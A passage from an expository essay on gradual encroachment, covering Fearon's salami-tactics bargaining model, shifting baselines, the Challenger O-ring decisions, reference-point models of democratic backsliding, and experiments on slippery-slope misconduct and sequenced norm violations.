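The denominator is what state 2 loses by giving up a unit of land, counting both the use of the land this period and worse odds later. With δ at 0.9, it is 5.5 for a slope of 0.5, 10 for a slope of 1, and 14.5 for a slope of 1.5. The numerator is what state 2 gains by putting off the war. At an even division, *p*(*x*) equals *x* whatever the slope, so the numerator is 0.1 in all three cases. State 2 therefore gives up less at the start when land matters more for the next round, with a first slice of about 0.018 at the low slope, 0.010 at the middle one and 0.007 at the high one.

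This is how state 1's share grows from one half:

| Periods elapsed | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.581 |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.694 |
| 30 | 0.689 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a slope of 0.5, state 1's share levels off at 0.7. When state 1 holds 0.6, its chance of winning a war has risen only to 0.55. State 2 holds 0.4 but could expect 0.45 from a war before costs, so peace is slightly less attractive to it than before, and it will give up only 0.009 more. Once state 1 holds 0.7, state 2 will give up nothing, because war and peace are worth the same to it. War offers a 40 per cent chance of 10, less the cost of 1, which is worth 3, and keeping its remaining 0.3 for ever is also worth 3.

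With a slope of 1.5, the gains compound. When state 1 holds 0.6, its chance of winning is 0.65, so state 2 holds more than it could expect to win by fighting and will give up more to keep the peace. From the twelfth period on, the slices are larger than the constant 0.01 of the middle case. The line for *p*(*x*) has a kink at a share of five-sixths, where state 1 becomes certain to win, and the formula for the slice no longer applies beyond that point. The 28th slice is 0.017, and the 29th, which crosses the kink, is 0.035. In the 30th period, state 2 surrenders its last 0.149 because it would otherwise suffer the damage of a war that it was sure to lose.

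The defender that will survive loses land fastest in the first ten periods, so an outsider watching only those periods would rank the three cases in the wrong order. After 20 periods the three shares are within 0.03 of each other, and the sizes of the latest slices (0.003, 0.010 and 0.013) predict what comes next better than the shares do. These results assume that the defender judges the slope correctly. If state 2 mistook a slope of 1.5 for 0.5, it would accept a first slice more than two and a half times as large as it should.

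The starting point also matters when gains compound. With a slope of 1.5 and a share of the territory below 0.3, state 1 has to give up land, even though it sets every division. A second kink occurs at a share of one-sixth, where state 1 loses all chance of winning a war. It ends up with a tenth of the territory, which is too little for state 2 to fight a war over.

### How much depends on who moves first

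State 1's right to set every division gives it a large advantage, so Fearon checked what happens under other rules. He allowed any form of bargaining in which both states can choose to fight in every period, and looked at peaceful sequences in which the border always moves the same way. The key condition is then whether a state would rather fight than live with the present division forever.

With a slope of 1, neither state would ever go to war, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the bargaining rules. With a slope of 0.5 and a war that costs each state 1, a sequence that starts at an even division must end between 0.3 and 0.7. The 0.7 in the table is the most that state 1 could get under any of these rules.

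The prediction that gains continue until one state is eliminated is less certain. With a slope of 1.5, both states could accept any division between 0.3 and 0.7 indefinitely, and Fearon conjectures that such a division would last if both had to agree to every change. State 2's decline from one half therefore depends on state 1's ability to act alone. That assumption fits incremental coercion better than treaty negotiation, because the challenger acts alone in a fait accompli.

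### Giving way with open eyes

State 2 is never deceived or distracted. It can calculate at the outset that it will lose everything in 50 periods, but it still accepts each slice because in any one period war is no better than conceding. As Fearon explains, nobody will believe a threat of war "over a small enough piece of salami".

The model produces something that looks like a shifting baseline. With a slope of 1, state 2 would at first go to war rather than let state 1 hold 0.6. Ten periods later state 1 does hold 0.6, and state 2 lets it have 0.61. The effective threshold, measured by total land lost, has risen, although the largest single slice state 2 tolerates is still 0.01. State 2 judges each slice from its present position because its chances in a war depend on what it holds now, not because it has forgotten the old border or grown used to its losses.

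Growing tolerance is therefore weak evidence that anyone's sense of what is normal has shifted. The defender's response to a change in its fortunes would be better evidence. If state 2 gained a powerful ally, it would want its land back at once if it were the kind of defender Fearon describes, but it might not if it had come to see the new border as normal.

Better information does not guarantee peace either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became readier to fight Germany as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way of accommodating him. Powell accepts that some uncertainty remained, but Britain's reason for going to war was not that it had underestimated how much it would take to satisfy Hitler.

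### When the smooth path breaks into war

Fearon's proof that war never happens requires that neither state likes risk for its own sake, that state 1 can divide the territory as finely as it wants, and that *p*(*x*) has no sudden jumps.

Suppose the slope is 0.5, a war reduces each state's payoff by 1, and the territory consists of four equal islands, none of which can usefully be shared. If each state holds two, the border stays where it is. State 2 would fight rather than give up an island, because a war is worth 4 to it and a single island is worth only 2.5, even if state 1 never asks for anything again. State 1 doesn't attack, because its two islands are worth 5 and a war is worth 4.

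If state 1 starts with one island, the states go to war. State 1 has a 0.375 chance of winning, which makes a war worth 2.75 to it, while its single island is worth only 2.5. It will fight unless it gets another island. State 2 values a war at 5.25 and keeping two islands at 5, so it refuses to give one up. Both would be better off than fighting if state 1 had a share of 0.3, but the islands can't be divided that way. Making the pieces smaller doesn't remove the problem if the states are patient enough. As δ approaches 1, state 2 loses more in later rounds from even a tiny fixed concession than it saves by avoiding war.

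A sudden jump in power can have the same effect. Suppose the border runs along a river and each state holds half the land. State 1 is somewhat better armed and has a 65 per cent chance of winning a war, but its chance would rise to 90 per cent if it held any land on state 2's bank. State 1 prefers a war, worth 5.5, to its present half, worth 5. State 2 gets 2.5 if it fights now. If it gives up even a narrow strip of its bank instead, it gets about 0.5 this period and then has almost no hope of resisting state 1.

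Both states would be better off if state 1 could take a tenth of the territory and stop for good, which would leave state 1 with 6 and state 2 with 4. But once its army is across the river, state 1 has an incentive to demand more, and nobody can hold it to a promise to stop. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as land of this kind, and Powell adds Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) describes a state's first nuclear weapon as another such jump.

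Fearon and Powell disagree about how large the jump must be to stop the small gains. In Fearon's model, any jump is enough if the states care sufficiently about the future. Powell objects that this result depends on treating war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible when the future matters enough. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the territory's value, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the value, the jump would have to be at least 25 percentage points. Most rivers and ridges probably don't make that much difference, so in Powell's version small gains should often continue despite them.

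War can also break out if the two states value the future differently. In a two-period version, Chadefaux found that there may be no peaceful division when the slope is steep and one state is less patient than the other. Suppose state 1 is growing stronger and could keep the peace by giving up land now and recovering it later. If it cares little about the future, it won't give up the land, and state 2 will fight before its own position gets worse.

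In Chadefaux's model, a peaceful agreement always exists if the states can bargain over military strength separately from land, because the rising state can give up enough weapons to make its restraint believable. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the United States agreed to destroy large warships it was still building. In Fearon's terms, a concession that adds nothing to the challenger's strength has a slope of zero, so one gain does not lead to another.

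### What the model leaves out

State 2 can only accept a slice or fight a war that eliminates one side. A smaller response, such as seizing a boat, would presumably make small slices harder to take, because the slice shrinks as the cost of responding falls. Fearon reported very similar results from unfinished work on a variant in which a war moves the border instead of ending the game.

The challenger may also be able to make smaller threats. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) studied an aggressor that can take a visible step with a small chance of starting a war. Taking such steps can let the aggressor extract payments even when war would hurt both sides and threatening all-out war would get it nothing.

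Schwarz and Sonin also explain why a victim might prefer to pay in instalments. An aggressor that has received everything at once has no further reason to keep the peace, while one that expects another payment next month does. In their model, however, this arrangement can fail if each extra unit of wealth matters less to a state the more it has, because the weaker side then dreads being wiped out and any payment brings that closer. In Fearon's model, peace holds under the same assumption. The results do not contradict each other because the models have different rules. In Schwarz and Sonin's, the victim chooses how much to pay and the aggressor chooses when to attack. Together, the results show that the peaceful outcome depends on details that would be hard to check in a real dispute.

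Fearon's model has only two states, and neither decides how much to spend on arms. Chadefaux shows that when there are three states, one that gives up strength to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the other, which can make war with the first neighbour the better choice.

In the model, states do not announce limits or lose reputation by ignoring them. It predicts that a state with no hope of winning will give up without fighting, but Finland fought the Soviet Union in 1939 when it could expect to lose. Fearon suggests that small states in this position may be building a reputation or hoping that another great power will step in, and that their leaders may have different interests from their citizens.

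## How repeated steps change what counts as normal

The defender in Fearon's account knows exactly how much it has lost and gives way because fighting would leave it worse off. A defender that judges each new act against the recent past can also come to tolerate more without deciding to.

Suppose the island's government opens a radar post to count the neighbour's patrol flights. The usual number is ten a week. Because the count varies, the ministry orders a response only when it is unusually high, and the staff at the post define "usual" as a running average. If *x*(*t*) is the number of flights in week *t* and *b*(*t*) is the baseline, they update the baseline each week by

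*b*(*t* + 1) = (1 − α)*b*(*t*) + α*x*(*t*)

where α is the weight they give to the latest week. The government responds only if *x*(*t*) exceeds *b*(*t*) by more than a margin *D*.

Let *D* be 3 and α be 0.2. In the first week the neighbour can fly 13 patrols without a response. The new baseline is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13, or 10.6, so the following week it can fly 13.6. Each week that the neighbour flies right up to the limit, the limit rises by α*D*, or 0.6. After 50 weeks the island tolerates 43 flights a week. If the staff had kept ten as their baseline, the limit would still be 13. (Nobody can fly six-tenths of a patrol. A neighbour that rounds down every week gets to 38.)

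The ministry's order has not changed, and the staff have followed it every week. If the neighbour had sent 43 aircraft in the first week, the count would have been 30 over the limit.

A longer memory slows this down but doesn't stop it. If flights grow by a steady amount *g* each week, the gap between the count and the baseline settles at *g*/α, so the government never responds as long as *g* is no more than α*D*. With α at 0.02, the limit is 16 after 50 weeks but reaches 43 after 500 weeks, a little under ten years. The government would detect the rise only if it used a fixed baseline or kept a separate tally of the small excesses.

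If the neighbour goes back to ten flights a week, the baseline also falls, and after 20 weeks the limit is close to 13 again. Under this rule, a challenger has to sustain its higher level of activity to keep the higher limit.

Few people calculate a weighted average to decide what is normal. We need evidence to know whether real baselines move as a weighted average would, and how fast.

### Memory

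In 1995 the marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists had lost track of how much life the sea once held. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its own early years as normal and measured any decline from there. *Shifting baselines* (Jackson, Alexander and Sala, 2011) summarises the idea by saying that each generation accepts a poorer natural world than the one before.

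This can happen even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose officers at the radar post serve for three years, treat the number of flights when they arrive as normal, and tolerate three more. The neighbour can then add three flights with each change of staff, and would take 30 years to go from 13 to 43.

Pauly's essay offered an argument rather than measurements. He told an interviewer in Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* that he wrote it quickly to fill a page after another contributor failed to deliver.

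Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used the weather to measure a moving baseline. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those containing weather words by county and week. As a fixed reference, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 for each county and week of the year.

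Since the 1980s some counties had warmed more than others, and by different amounts in different seasons, so two counties could have equally unusual weeks but different recent histories. Moore and colleagues related the number of weather posts to how far that week's temperature was from its 1980s average, and how far it had been in each of the previous 15 years. They allowed for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

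In cold weather, a week 3°C below the old average drew extra comment when such cold was new, but none in a county that had been that cold for more than five years in a row. The estimated baseline depended on the weather two to eight years earlier, and most heavily on the weather two to four years earlier. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, but that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places. When Moore and colleagues included drier places, the effect of heat shrank and the margins of error became large.

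The posts cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different histories rather than from following the same people for a decade. Even so, the change is much too fast to come from one generation replacing another, as it did among Pauly's scientists. The people who post about the weather apparently lose the old baseline themselves within a few years.

Moore and colleagues then applied their estimated baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of the American climate in this century. The warming is very large relative to 1981 to 2010, but barely above zero relative to a baseline that follows a few years behind. With that moving baseline, people would find the weather cooler than they expected in about a quarter of years. The same thing happens with the patrol flights, where a steady rise never gets far ahead of the average.

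The researchers also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. People wrote more negatively in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid ones. This effect did not fade even after five to ten years of the same conditions, when people had stopped remarking on the weather.

Moore and colleagues warn that storms, floods and other acute events may not come to seem normal the way average temperatures do. A patrol aircraft flying low over the harbour might be more like a storm than a change in average temperature, so their five-year figure is not an estimate of how soon islanders would get used to it.

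### Precedent

An organisation with perfect records can still lose its baseline, because the deviations it has approved can become its new standard. The best-studied case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying the decisions behind the launch. She called what she found the *normalization of deviance*, meaning that people in an organisation had come to accept what outsiders would have considered a fault, or what was a fault under their own original design.

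The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced those decisions to the 1970s. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, so the original baseline for damage was zero.

In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Each joint had a second ring as a backup, but tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure and the backup might not seal. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Several of them still believed that the second ring would work in nearly every case.

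In February 1984 two more rings came back eroded. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Because of this 0.005-inch margin, the reviewers approved the next flight and officially accepted that some erosion might occur, even though the designers had ruled it out.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Hot gas got past the first sealing ring in two of the main joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might show the same behaviour, and called this "not desirable" but "acceptable".

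The worst damage came on a flight that April. When engineers took apart a joint at the booster's nozzle in June, they found that the first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. The backup ring had also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every later flight. He told the Commission that the reviews had to establish whether new damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held.

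By then the engineers had an explanation for the 0.171 inches. The earlier maximum was based on a ring that sealed, and they believed that a weak leak test had let a faulty one through. They relied on a higher-pressure test, which was more likely to expose a bad ring. But the higher-pressure air also blew holes in the protective putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission that they had known about this side effect.

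In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes a sequence that recurred across space shuttle launches. Engineers found damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it and formally classed it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the decision became a precedent for the next one.

A standard based on experience can move faster than an average. Suppose the radar staff take the highest count they have ever let pass as their baseline:

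*b*(*t* + 1) = the larger of *b*(*t*) and *x*(*t*)

A neighbour that flies three patrols above the record every week then raises the limit by three a week instead of 0.6, and after 50 weeks the island tolerates 163 patrols. Quiet weeks don't lower the limit, because past precedents still count. NASA's reviews were less mechanical because they also relied on calculations and tests. But the deepest erosion in any of the shuttle's main joints still dated from 1981, so a reviewer who compared later damage in those joints with the record could always find worse damage on an earlier safe flight.

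Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped the process. Engineers and managers had set the precedents together, so neither group could see them from outside. Tight budgets and a crowded schedule had made it ordinary to trade some safety against cost. And the reviews cut down the evidence as it went up, from thick packets of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

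### Expectation

People can also judge an act by comparing it with what they feared would happen. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato build a model on this idea to explain why elected leaders who attack democratic norms sometimes become more popular, even where most voters value those norms.

The leader moves first, and either respects a norm or challenges it, for instance by threatening the courts. Citizens don't know how extreme he is. If he makes the challenge, they form an expectation of how far he will go. He then either carries the attack through or partly backs down, and they judge him by

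*v* = *u* + η(*u* − *ū*)

where *u* is how good or bad the outcome is for a citizen, *ū* is the outcome she expected after the challenge, and η is the weight she puts on the difference.

Suppose a citizen cares only about the norm. If the leader leaves the courts alone, as she expected, *u* and *v* are both 0. A full attack would lower *u* to −1, and a partial retreat would still leave it at −0.4. Suppose also that five out of six leaders who threaten the courts would carry out the full attack. Once a leader makes the threat, she expects *u* to be −0.9 on average. If he backs down and η is 1, her judgement of him, *v*, is −0.4 + (−0.4 + 0.9) = +0.1, so she thinks better of him than if he had done nothing, even though he has left her worse off.

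This works only if she is unsure what kind of leader he is. If she knew he would back down, she would expect to lose 0.4, feel no relief, and judge him at −0.4. An opportunist therefore gains from being hard to distinguish from an extremist. Grillo and Prato show that this opportunism becomes more common when citizens are less certain of their leader's aims. They connect this with weak political parties and with politicians who build a personal following on social media. Relief must also carry enough weight. If the damage after a retreat is 0.4, η must be at least a quarter, or every leader who makes a challenge will carry it through.

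In the model, stronger checks by the courts can make such attacks on norms more frequent but milder. If judges could hold the damage to 0.3 while citizens still expected 0.9, the retreat would bring even more relief, and citizens' judgement would rise from +0.1 to +0.3.

The neighbour's patrols never exceed what the island will tolerate, but the leader in Grillo and Prato's account opens with something most citizens oppose, accepts a loss of popularity, and then partly backs down. Here the baseline moves through one large demand and a retreat rather than a series of small steps. The radar post's rule can produce a similar result for a different reason. If the neighbour sends 40 aircraft in the first week, the government responds, but the staff still include the 40 in their average. This raises the baseline from 10 to 16, and the following week 19 flights pass without a response.

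Grillo and Prato support the model with opinion polls from several countries. In August 2019 Boris Johnson's government suspended the British Parliament for five weeks, which 30 per cent supported and 46 per cent opposed. Johnson's net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and Johnson promised to respect the ruling. By the end of October his net approval was +2. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's party had the Istanbul mayoral election of March 2019 annulled, lost the rerun, and accepted the result. His net approval fell from −2.2 to −6.6 in April and had reached +1.3 by September.

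These cases show the predicted fall and recovery, but they don't show that relief caused the recovery. Johnson also reached a new agreement with the European Union that October, which had been his main promise. A third case is weaker because Poland's ruling party regained only part of the support it lost. The party dropped a near-total ban on abortion in October 2016 after mass protests, and its support fell from about 40 per cent to 35, then rose to 38.

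The polls are more useful as evidence against two rival explanations. In these cases, leaders retreated and their popularity then recovered. If the public had become numb to violations, leaders would have had no reason to retreat. If leaders had been testing how much the public would stand, a retreat would have meant that the test had gone badly, and it should have come with a sharp fall in popularity.

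The main model covers a single episode. Such episodes add up only if the leader keeps what he gained by the partial retreat, or if citizens begin the next episode with lower expectations than they had before the first. Approval polls do not measure either of these.

### Telling a shifted baseline from a costly one

Two islands might both tolerate 43 flights a week for different reasons. Staff on the first have come to regard 40 as normal. Staff on the second remember when there were ten and resent every extra aircraft, but they do nothing because a response would cost too much.

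Officials on an island may stop complaining because the flights now seem normal to them or because they think resistance is hopeless, and their silence doesn't show which. Moore and colleagues also found that people stopped commenting on the weather while it still lowered their mood. Asking people what they remember isn't much better, since an officer can know that there were once ten flights a week and still regard 40 as normal.

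Fearon's defender would want its land back if it gained a powerful ally, which suggests a better test: make a response cheaper while the flights stay the same, and see whether the defender's limit returns to where it began or stays near the challenger's latest position. If an ally pays to station fighters on both islands, a defender that has counted from ten all along can afford to respond to anything above 13. A defender whose baseline has shifted still counts from 40 and tolerates 43. The cheaper response might shrink its margin from 3 to 1, but its limit would then be 41, not 11.

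An interruption can also distinguish the two cases. Suppose the neighbour cuts its patrols to ten a week for 20 weeks and then sends 43 aircraft at once. On the first island the running average has fallen, so the staff raise the alarm. On the second a response still costs as much, so the government lets the flights pass again. This test is less reliable, because a sudden return could look like the start of an invasion, and a defender might fight even if it had tolerated 43 flights when they were familiar.

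In practice, how hard it is to respond seldom changes without the baseline changing too. An ally usually sends fighters because somebody is worried, and that worry may restore the old baseline. A new government may find it easier to respond, but its ministers also bring their own baselines.

The dispute over the shuttle is about whether NASA officials knew the joints were dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, accused NASA of playing Russian roulette, saying it knew the danger and flew because it had got away with it last time. Vaughan thinks the officials had sincerely come to believe that the joints were safe enough. She found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle, where it meant that engineers had followed the normal procedure. Waiving the launch constraint was also a formal procedure and required an extra review.

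Vaughan's best evidence concerns how hard it was to object. The booster engineers who opposed the final launch had earlier caused a two-month delay, and NASA had postponed that launch three times. People could evidently stop a flight when they saw a reason to, which suggests that for years they did not consider the eroded rings reason enough. But the booster project's chief engineer told her that a redesign needed a strong justification because "it costs dollars and schedule". The delays therefore help explain why the engineers let the shuttle fly, but not why the joint went so long without a permanent fix.

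The record of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, does not fully fit either account. In July 1985 he warned his vice president in a memo that a failure in one of the main joints could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was an official category at NASA, which applied it to more than 700 parts, so the word alarmed managers less than it alarmed the Commission. But Boisjoly also went beyond official terms, calling the decision to keep flying "mistakenly accepted" and writing of his "honest and very real fear". He had noticed how far the standard had moved, yet by Vaughan's own account he agreed for another six months, until the night before the launch, that the boosters were an acceptable risk.

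## What experiments show about gradual and abrupt violations

NASA's reviewers saw the damage to the shuttle's seals build up over several flights. Nobody can know whether they would have grounded the shuttle if the first damaged ring had come back with 0.171 inches missing. An experiment can compare gradual and abrupt violations by leading one group to a violation in small steps, presenting another group with the same violation all at once, and counting how many people in each group object. If slow growth dulls people's judgement, fewer people in the first group should object.

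### Watching someone else cheat

For years, the usual evidence that people accept cheating more readily when it grows slowly was *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). The paper reported four laboratory studies in which people checked others' claims and could let false ones pass. Gino and Bazerman named their finding the "slippery-slope effect".

The first study had 76 participants, most of them students in the north-eastern United States. Over 16 rounds, they looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, with estimates of the money inside, and decided whether to approve each estimate. To approve one, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about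 40 cents a round, also reached $14 in the eleventh round, and stayed there. These estimates were more than 10 per cent too high from the fourth round on.

Participants earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved and nothing for rejecting one. The computer checked one round in ten at random and charged a $5 penalty for approving an estimate outside the permitted range. Approving a false $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so even someone who knew it was false had almost no financial reason to approve or reject it. Gino and Bazerman designed the payments to resemble the position of an auditor, who does better by pleasing the client unless somebody checks.

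Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same $14 estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. The abrupt group's approval rate rose from 3 per cent in the eleventh round to 37 per cent in the sixteenth. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants either got used to the inflated figures or began to doubt their own perception.

In the second study, 74 new participants went through the same first 12 rounds. In the two rounds at $14, the gradual group approved 43 per cent of the estimates and the abrupt group 12 per cent. (The published significance test is based on 200 judgements, although 74 people judging two jars each make only 148. The difference is still far too large to put down to chance after correcting this.) The participants then estimated the contents of four more jars themselves, and earned money only if they came within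 10 per cent. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The gradual group thought the jars were fuller than they were, but had not come to believe that they held $14.

Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that people's judgement had shifted without their knowing it. In a third study, they did not pay some participants for approving estimates, and they gave everyone word fragments to complete, to see whether words about wrongdoing came to mind. They concluded from the four studies that at least part of the effect came from a failure to notice.

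The results of the first two studies might instead reflect how well each group could judge the amounts. After three practice pictures, nobody told the participants how much money a jar held. The abrupt group then saw ten accurate estimates, which would have taught them what $10 in pennies looks like. The gradual group saw only three estimates within 10 per cent of the true amount. They therefore had less information for judging the $14 estimates, and might have approved more of them even if their attitude to cheating had not changed. Similarly, an officer who joins the radar post with only last month's log has the wrong baseline because he lacks the old records, and he could correct it by reading them.

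The finding is now in serious doubt. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper, which repeated the original procedure as closely as possible and did not confirm the original result. In a statement dated 25 February 2025, he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. The statement appears in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report who collected and held the data. Bazerman reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he had never had access to the raw data, and that he lacked what he would need to reproduce the published results. FORRT's list of recorded replications for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* includes one attempt for this paper, presumably the same one, and marks it as failed.

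One failed replication does not prove that the effect is zero. Researchers may call a replication failed because the new estimate was close to zero or because it was too imprecise to be conclusive, and neither Bazerman's statement nor the FORRT list includes a figure. But the original groups had fewer than 40 people each, and one of the two people who published the result no longer believes it, so the claim that auditors, regulators or coast guards overlook slow violations now needs other evidence.

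### Doing wrong oneself

The best-known alternatives are experiments on people who cheat or bribe, and they disagree.

In four experiments reported in *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when it was at its full level from the start. They explain this by "moral disengagement", Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* explains the result by saying that someone who has got away with a minor offence, such as taking pens from work, finds it easier to justify a more serious one.

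*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) also reports four experiments, which found the opposite for bribery. In the game, as PsyPost describes it, players bid against each other and could bribe a public official to favour them. Some could invite him on a private holiday straight away, which guaranteed them an advantage in the later rounds. Others could first invite him to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the rounds, and then add the holiday to gain an advantage in all of them. Both routes cost the same in total. Players were much more likely to pay for the holiday when they could do it in one move. A second experiment, which added a version with a milder second bribe, had a similar result.

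Part of this gap may arise because the gradual route gives players two chances to refuse. If 60 per cent of players would offer a bribe on any one occasion, and the decisions are independent, 60 per cent will take the direct route to the holiday but only 36 per cent will complete both steps of the gradual one. Real decisions are not independent. A player who has paid for the banquet has shown that she is willing to bribe, which should make the second step more likely, but she may also stop there because she feels she has done enough.

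Both sets of results may be right, because the tasks differ. Each player in the bribery game had to start the corruption herself, and she could see that the banquet was a bribe. In the cheating experiments, the temptation grew while people kept doing the same kind of task. A person may drift into wrongdoing when her circumstances change gradually, but still hesitate when she has to choose each step.

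In six experiments reported in *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) found that repeated dishonest acts can turn into continuous dishonesty, in which one act makes the next more likely. Drawing people's attention to their own self-interest made this pattern less likely.

All these experiments bear more on the challenger than on the defender, because none of the participants had to decide whether to stop somebody else. If Welsh and colleagues are right, a captain who has gone half a mile over the line will find the next half mile easier to excuse, and a campaign can grow without a plan, as Kenez thinks it did in Hungary. If the bribery result applies, a government that would be uncomfortable with a long series of small offences might still take one large opportunity. A defender doesn't need to excuse the challenger's offence to herself, but she does have to notice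 it and think it worth the trouble of objecting.

People can judge outside events and their own past decisions at the same time. NASA's reviewers were judging seals, but they were also judging their own earlier decisions to fly. Similarly, an official who let a boat pass at eleven miles and signed the letter about it has his own decision to justify when the next boat comes to ten. Experiments on personal dishonesty may tell us something about him, though none of their participants had to defend an earlier decision about someone else.

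### A governor who breaks the rules six times

The most direct evidence on watchers comes from *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025), a survey experiment with 4,234 American adults in January 2024. Participants read about an imaginary governor of their own state who took six actions, three months apart. After each action, they said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election, which lets citizens dismiss an official before the term ends.

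Yeung made it hard for respondents to turn against the governor by having him share their party and their views on school funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. Respondents with no party got a governor from one of the two parties at random. Most earlier experiments had asked people to choose between two candidates on a single occasion, so they could not show when someone would stop supporting a politician.

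To order the actions by severity, Yeung first asked another 1,568 Americans how harmful each one was to democracy. From least to most harmful, in their view, the governor

1. barred election officials from taking money from non-partisan charities that help to run elections;
2. supervised police investigations of politicians and their associates;
3. banned rallies in the state capital by extremists from the other party;
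4. ruled by executive order when opposing legislators did not pass the laws he wanted;
5. signed a map of voting districts that gave his party extra seats although it was falling in the polls;
6. proposed abolishing the bipartisan election commission so that his party would have more control over elections.

About a quarter of the respondents saw the actions in this order, and another quarter saw them in reverse. A third group saw them in the mixed order 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1. The last group read about a governor who did six controversial things that broke no democratic principle, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the state budget.

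The governor initially lost the most support when respondents saw his most harmful action first and the milder ones later. After one action, 52 per cent of those who had seen the most harmful one voted to remove him, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen the mildest. After two actions, the figures were about 68 and 46 per cent. By the sixth, the order made almost no difference, and only 18 or 19 per cent of respondents in each of the three groups had never voted to remove him. For the governor whose actions were controversial but democratic, that share was 40 per cent.

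Yeung uses hazard ratios to compare how likely respondents who had not yet voted to remove the governor were to do so at the next opportunity. Compared with the group whose governor broke no democratic principle, this chance was 37 per cent higher in the rising order, 43 per cent higher in the mixed order and 81 per cent higher in the falling order. Respondents in the falling order were 32 per cent more likely to vote to remove him at any given point than those in the rising order, with a margin of error from 20 to 45 per cent.

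These ratios are averages over the six decisions. The difference between the two orders was largest at the start and later reversed. Of the respondents who still kept the governor after two actions, about two-thirds of those in the rising order removed him during the next four, compared with about two-fifths of those in the falling order. By then, the people most easily alarmed by the falling order had already voted against him. The rising order therefore delayed votes against the governor but had not reduced their number by the end.

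Yeung had predicted that the rising order would serve the governor best. It did better than the falling order, but not clearly better than the mixed one. The estimated chance of removal was 4.4 per cent lower in the rising order than in the mixed order, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher.

Party feeling explained little of the remaining tolerance. Respondents who liked their own party much more than the other were slightly more likely to keep the governor throughout, by two to five percentage points per standard deviation (a typical difference between respondents). Independents were especially slow to remove him in the falling order, and Yeung found no convincing reason for this.

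### Did the respondents lose their baseline?

A voter whose baseline never moved would also take longer to remove the governor in the rising order, so the delay alone doesn't show that baselines shift. Suppose she keeps a running total of the harm he has done, starting from zero, and votes against him when it gets too high. The total grows faster if he begins with the worst action, so she will remove him sooner. By the sixth action he has done the same things in every order, so the order doesn't affect whether she eventually removes him.

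A voter who compares each action only with the previous one would behave differently. In Yeung's preliminary survey, the mildest action scored 50 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and the worst scored 68. When the actions come in rising order, this voter sees harm jump by 50 at the first action and then rise by a total of 18 over the next five. If she doesn't object to the first, she has little reason to object to the others.

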